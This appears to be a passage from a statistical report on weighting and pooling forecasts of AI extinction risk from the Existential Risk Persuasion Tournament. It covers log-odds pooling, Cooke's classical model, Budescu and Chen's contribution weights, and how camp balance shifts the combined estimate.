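| Hours of engagement (H) | Differences in knowledge, and in worry that led people to study AI |
| Non-AI risk estimates (N) | A general tendency towards high or low numbers |
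| Forecast date (D) | The effects of news that only later respondents had seen, such as the o3 announcement |

If b₁ is 0.2, someone who scored one standard deviation better on AI than an otherwise similar person typically gives odds of extinction 1.6 times as high (10^0.2), for example about 1.6% instead of 1%. If b₁ is −0.2, they would typically give about 0.6% instead of 1%.

To find where any link comes from, the analyst could start with the AI score alone, then add camp and date, then the non-AI estimates, and finally engagement. If adding camp reduces b₁ to zero, the link came from the difference between experts and superforecasters. If b₁ falls only when engagement is added, more knowledgeable or more interested people were both more accurate and more worried, but the regression alone can't show whether what they learned made them worried.

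The non-AI estimates would also make the result more precise. With 169 people and a standard deviation of 1.75 in log odds, the margin of error for b₁ is about 0.26 when the model includes only the AI score, or a factor of 1.8 in the odds. If the other terms explain half the variation in extinction estimates and a fifth of the variation in AI scores, the margin falls to 0.21, or a factor of 1.6. Noise in the AI scores would still bias b₁ towards zero, so the analyst should report how reliable the scores are.

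The model should also include the product of A and C, so that b₁ can differ between the camps. Otherwise, opposite relationships in the two camps could cancel out. But the XPT had so few AI experts that a separate estimate for them would be very uncertain. The analyst should also repeat the calculation using ranks, to include the seven people who gave extinction zero probability.

The regression can't show the views of people who never joined. It also can't distinguish skill from a habit of expecting fast progress if that habit improves accuracy on every AI question. Because analysts can choose from many sets of variables, they could easily find a significant result by chance, so they should publish their main model before looking at the data. That model could reasonably include camp, date and non-AI estimates, with a second version that adds engagement.

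The Forecasting Research Institute could run most of this analysis now. The XPT recorded people's camps, their estimates for several hazards and roughly how much they had worked on existential risk. Its participants also shared a deadline, so it matters less when each forecast was made. The AI Digest survey has more respondents whose AI forecasts have been scored, but it seems not to have included questions about other hazards. LEAP has both experts and superforecasters, and its organizers could still ask them about hours of study and non-AI risks before most of its AI questions resolve.

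## How weighting individuals by accuracy changes the combined estimate

Giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would probably change the XPT's combined estimate of AI extinction risk very little, because accuracy had almost no correlation with extinction estimates. The method of combining estimates and the balance between experts and superforecasters affect the result more.

### Means, medians and average log odds

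Suppose Ruth puts the risk at 10% and Omar puts it at 0.001%. The mean of their estimates is 5%. Averaging their log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.1%. Statisticians call this method geometric or logarithmic pooling. If Omar had said 1%, a thousand times as much, the mean would have risen only to 5.5%, but the log-odds estimate would have risen to 3.2%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes logarithmic pooling as taking experts seriously when they assign low probabilities.

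Which method is right depends on the situation. If you believe that either Ruth or Omar has the correct probability but have no idea which, your own probability should be the mean of theirs. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), averaging log odds is exactly right in other situations, such as when two people's reports rest on equally large samples of evidence and you want the average of the samples.

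For the XPT, the choice makes a large difference. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) combined both camps' non-zero estimates of the yearly risk of AI extinction. The table converts the results into a risk by 2100, assuming a constant yearly risk.

| Method | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Mean | 9% |
| Median | 1.0% |
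| Average log odds | 0.43% |

Grilo left out the seven people who answered zero, six of whom were superforecasters. Replacing each zero with one in a billion would cut the log-odds result from 0.43% to 0.22% but hardly change the median.

Extremising, which moves a combined forecast further from 50%, has also improved scores in forecasting tournaments, and Metaculus uses it for its record-weighted forecast. Multiplying the average log odds by 1.5 would reduce an estimate of 0.43% to 0.03%. This seems hard to justify for extinction, because 50% is not a sensible starting point for such an unlikely event, and tournaments have too few questions with probabilities this low to show whether extremising helps at that level.

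### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and risk analysts often need estimates of quantities that nobody can measure in time. The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s, combines experts' estimates of such quantities, weighting each expert by their performance on calibration questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst can check but the experts don't know.

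Experts answer with percentiles, and the model gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least as badly by luck. Suppose Ruth and Omar each give 90% ranges for ten quantities, and the truth falls outside one of Ruth's ranges and five of Omar's. A well-calibrated person would miss at least once 65% of the time and at least five times 0.16% of the time. The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. The model multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, so even if Omar's information score is twice Ruth's, she gets about 200 times his weight. Experts below a cutoff for statistical accuracy get no weight.

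Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the model on 33 professional studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. They calculated each expert's weight from performance on 80% of the calibration questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good.

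Performance weighting improved the combined forecasts by narrowing their ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts had lower statistical accuracy than the equally weighted ones, but about twice the information. This advantage may not carry over to extinction estimates, which are single probabilities rather than ranges.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that weighting experts' medians by performance improved single-number predictions by 43% compared with averaging the medians equally. Combining the experts' full distributions and then taking the median improved predictions over the same baseline by 29% with equal weights and 58% with performance weights. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the experts' uncertainty, which an analyst can't do when each person gives only one probability.

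The classical model can also give almost all the weight to one expert. In 12 of the 33 studies, the weighted combination coincided with the best individual expert. Relying so heavily on one forecaster would be risky in the XPT, because individual extinction estimates vary so widely.

### Budescu and Chen's contribution weights

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weight people by how much they improve the group's forecast. For each resolved question, they score the group's average forecast with and without a given person. The average difference across questions is that person's contribution. They give no weight to people with negative contributions and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

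For example, suppose ten people, including Ruth, give an average probability of 30% to an event that happens, and Ruth says 75%. Without her, the average would have been 25%. On the scale that Budescu and Chen use, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 75, the group scores 51.0 with Ruth and 43.8 without her, so she contributes 7.2 points. If the other nine had also averaged 75%, she would have contributed nothing, although her own forecast would have been just as accurate.

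Budescu and Chen tested the method on 104 current-affairs questions from a public forecasting site. They kept the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten questions, and predicted the outcome of each question using weights calculated from the other questions.

| People included | Weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 220 with positive contributions | In proportion to contribution | 88.3 |
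| 220 with positive contributions | Equal | 86.5 |
| All 420 | Equal | 83.7 |
| 220 with the best past scores | Based on past scores | 80.1 |
| All 420 | Based on past scores | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between the equally weighted average and a perfect score. About 60% of this gain came from just dropping people who made the group less accurate. The method also beat equal weights on 71 of 90 later questions. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a multi-year geopolitical tournament.

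Weighting people by their past scores did worse than weighting them equally. Budescu and Chen attribute this to highly correlated forecasts: nearly everyone does well on the same questions and badly on the others, so individual scores are a poor guide to who adds information. The volunteers also chose their own questions, and their raw scores, unlike the XPT's standardized scores, were not adjusted for question difficulty.

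Contribution weights would be risky for the XPT's AI questions because they would favour anyone who expected faster progress than the group did, whether that expectation came from skill or enthusiasm. Reciprocal scoring gives no such advantage to people who disagree with the group.

Being good at one kind of forecast may also be a weak predictor of being good at another. Budescu and Chen applied their method to professional economists' forecasts of European inflation and economic growth, made nine months ahead. Only 27% of the economists improved the group's forecasts of both, 32% improved neither, and 41% improved just one. If about half improved each forecast, we would expect about 50% to improve just one by chance. The link may be even weaker between forecasts of AI benchmarks and human extinction, which are much less alike than inflation and growth.

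### How far weights can move an average

The effect of any set of weights depends on only three numbers. Let x be a person's extinction estimate in base-10 log odds and w the weight they receive. The weighted mean of the estimates is the mean of wx divided by the mean of w. The covariance of w and x is the mean of wx minus the product of their separate means, so

weighted mean − plain mean = covariance(w, x) / mean(w).

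A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, which gives

weighted mean − plain mean = r × CV × s.

Here r is the correlation between the weights and the estimates, and s is the standard deviation of the estimates. CV, the coefficient of variation, measures how unequal the weights are. It is their standard deviation divided by their mean.

For example, suppose Ruth's estimate is 9.1% and Omar's is 0.1%, which are −1 and −3 in base-10 log odds. Their unweighted mean is −2 and their standard deviation is 1. If Ruth gets a weight of 1.5 and Omar gets 0.5, the CV of the weights is 0.5. The correlation between weights and estimates is 1, because Ruth has both the higher estimate and the higher weight. The formula gives a change of 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the mean rises from −2 to −1.5, or from 1.0% to 3.1%.

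If the correlation (r) is zero, as it roughly was in the XPT, even very unequal weights don't change the combined estimate. We can estimate how large the change could be by using a correlation of 0.15, the edge of the margin of error.

With a spread of 1.2 in log odds and a CV of 0.5, the change is 0.15 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.09, or a factor of 1.2. The XPT's non-zero estimates have a larger spread, about 1.75, which raises the factor to 1.35. But a spread of 1.2 may be reasonable if the very lowest answers are treated as roughly equivalent.

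Keeping only the most accurate quarter of participants means giving them a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. The CV is then 1.73, but r falls to 0.11 because a weight of 0 or 1 measures accuracy only crudely. The change is 0.11 × 1.73 × 1.75 = 0.33, or a factor of 2.2.

The table compares four weighting schemes. Its last column shows how much the combined estimate would typically change if accuracy and extinction estimates were unrelated. This change is never exactly zero because the weights would still favour some people by luck.

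| Weights | Change with a spread of 1.2 | Change with a spread of 1.75 | Typical change by luck (spread of 1.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (CV of 0.5) | 1.2 times | 1.35 times | 1.2 times |
| Zero for the less accurate half, proportional to accuracy for the rest | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Most accurate quarter only | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Six most accurate people only | 2.5 times | 3.8 times | 5 times |

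Each of these changes could raise or lower the estimate. Keeping only the most accurate quarter of forecasters, for example, could move it from 0.43% up to about 0.9% or down to about 0.2%. More selective schemes have larger effects, but luck also influences the result more. In Budescu and Chen's inflation data, the average of the six best contributors was more accurate than that of any larger group, but the XPT's extinction estimates vary so much that six people would be far too few.

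More reliable accuracy scores could change the combined estimate more. If the XPT's scores have a reliability of 0.3, a correlation of 0.15 between those scores and risk estimates implies a correlation of about 0.27 between true skill and risk estimates. Using only the most skilled quarter of forecasters would then change the combined estimate by a factor of about four, but nobody can yet identify those people.

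### Weighting individuals and choosing a camp

Switching from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% to the AI experts' 3% changes the estimate by a factor of about eight. Each group is therefore a factor of about 2.8 from the geometric midpoint between them. That is the fairer comparison with the factor of 2.2 above, which measures the distance from the average of everyone to the most accurate quarter. However, the difference between the groups was observed, while the factor of 2.2 assumes a correlation that the XPT did not find.

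Someone who doesn't want to choose between the camps can average the log odds of their medians. The result depends on how much weight the experts get.

| Weight on AI experts | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 75% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 0.6% |
| 0% | 0.38% |

If every individual counts equally, each camp's weight depends on how many of its members were recruited, and the organizers did not choose those numbers to reflect how much each camp's opinion should count. According to Hadshar, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts estimated AI extinction risk, so the experts made up 25% of the two groups. If each camp's median is close to its average in log odds, counting everyone equally gives a combined estimate of about 0.6%. If there had been 88 AI experts and 29 superforecasters with the same views, the estimate would have been about 1.8%.

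The analyst must also decide whether to include experts on other subjects. Grilo counts 163 answers to the AI extinction question, including the zeros, so about 46 came from people outside these two groups.

Weighting by accuracy would not correct the imbalance, because the camps were about equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions and each would keep roughly the same share of the total weight. Scoring people only on AI questions would give the experts more weight. If the average AI expert received twice the average superforecaster's weight, the experts' share would rise from 25% to 40% and the combined estimate from 0.6% to 0.9%. This increase would reflect only the difference between the camps.

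An analyst could make the estimate clearer by first combining people within each camp, using accuracy weights if desired, and then stating how much weight each camp gets. Readers who disagree with the experts' share could then substitute their own. The estimate would be about the same with 20 superforecasters as with 100, because a camp's size would affect only how precisely the analyst knows its average.

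### Equal weights when scores are noisy

Performance weights are appealing because equal weighting gives someone who answered carelessly the same influence as someone who spent days on the question. Evidence from Cooke's method and from Budescu and Chen's suggests that performance weights can do better than equal weights on questions that resolve, especially if some members of the group are poor forecasters. But the XPT had already selected its participants, who were far more accurate than the public, so there may be less to gain from dropping the worst of them.

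Noisy accuracy scores also reduce the benefit of weighting. In the earlier example, Ruth's probabilities were typically wrong by 10 percentage points and Omar's by 20, with independent errors. The ideal weights are inversely proportional to the squares of these errors, so Ruth should get 80% and Omar 20%. The combined forecast's typical error would then be 8.9 points, compared with 11.2 for equal weights. But if Omar scores better by luck and the analyst gives him the 80%, the typical error is 16.1 points.

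The next table allows for the chance, about one in five after 38 questions, that Omar scores better.

| Weight on whoever scored better | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.2 points |
| 68% | 10.4 points |
| 80% | 10.8 points |
| 100% | 12.6 points |

The best weights therefore give Ruth more weight than Omar, but not all of it. Giving Ruth all the weight is worse than weighting the two equally. Even the best weights improve on equal ones by less than a percentage point, although Ruth is twice as accurate as Omar. If Ruth and Omar also shared an error, such as underestimating AI progress, no choice of weights could remove it.

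Performance weights based on small samples are also unstable in real studies. Colson and Cooke report that removing one calibration question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. In one of their 33 studies, performance weights did worse than equal weights on new questions no matter how many calibration questions the analysts used to set them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that plain averaging often beats more sophisticated methods because these tend to overfit to chance patterns in past data.

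An analyst can compromise by shrinking the weights towards equality. If v is a person's performance weight, scaled so that the average is 1, the shrunken weight is

w = 1 + λ(v − 1).

A λ of 0 gives equal weights, and a λ of 1 gives full performance weights. The change in the combined log odds is proportional to λ, and so is the effect of luck.

The reliability of the accuracy scores is a reasonable starting value for λ, because it measures how much of someone's lead over the average is likely to be real. With λ at 0.3, a scheme that otherwise keeps only the most accurate quarter would give those people a weight of 1.9 and everyone else 0.7. The largest change in the example above would shrink from a factor of 2.2 to 1.26, and the typical change due to luck from 1.7 to 1.2. Someone who thought only half of a person's skill on short-range questions carries over to questions about extinction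 could halve λ to 0.15, which would reduce the largest change to a factor of about 1.1.

No published XPT extinction estimate seems to weight people by accuracy, but an analyst could calculate one from *xpt-lib*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public data release. It contains every participant's anonymized forecasts and lists the experts' specialties, so the analyst would mainly need to add the outcomes of the 38 resolved questions. Participants gave five percentiles on many questions about quantities, which is enough to try Cooke's method too. The analyst should choose the pooling method, λ and the experts' share before seeing the results, because each choice could change the estimate more than the accuracy scores do.
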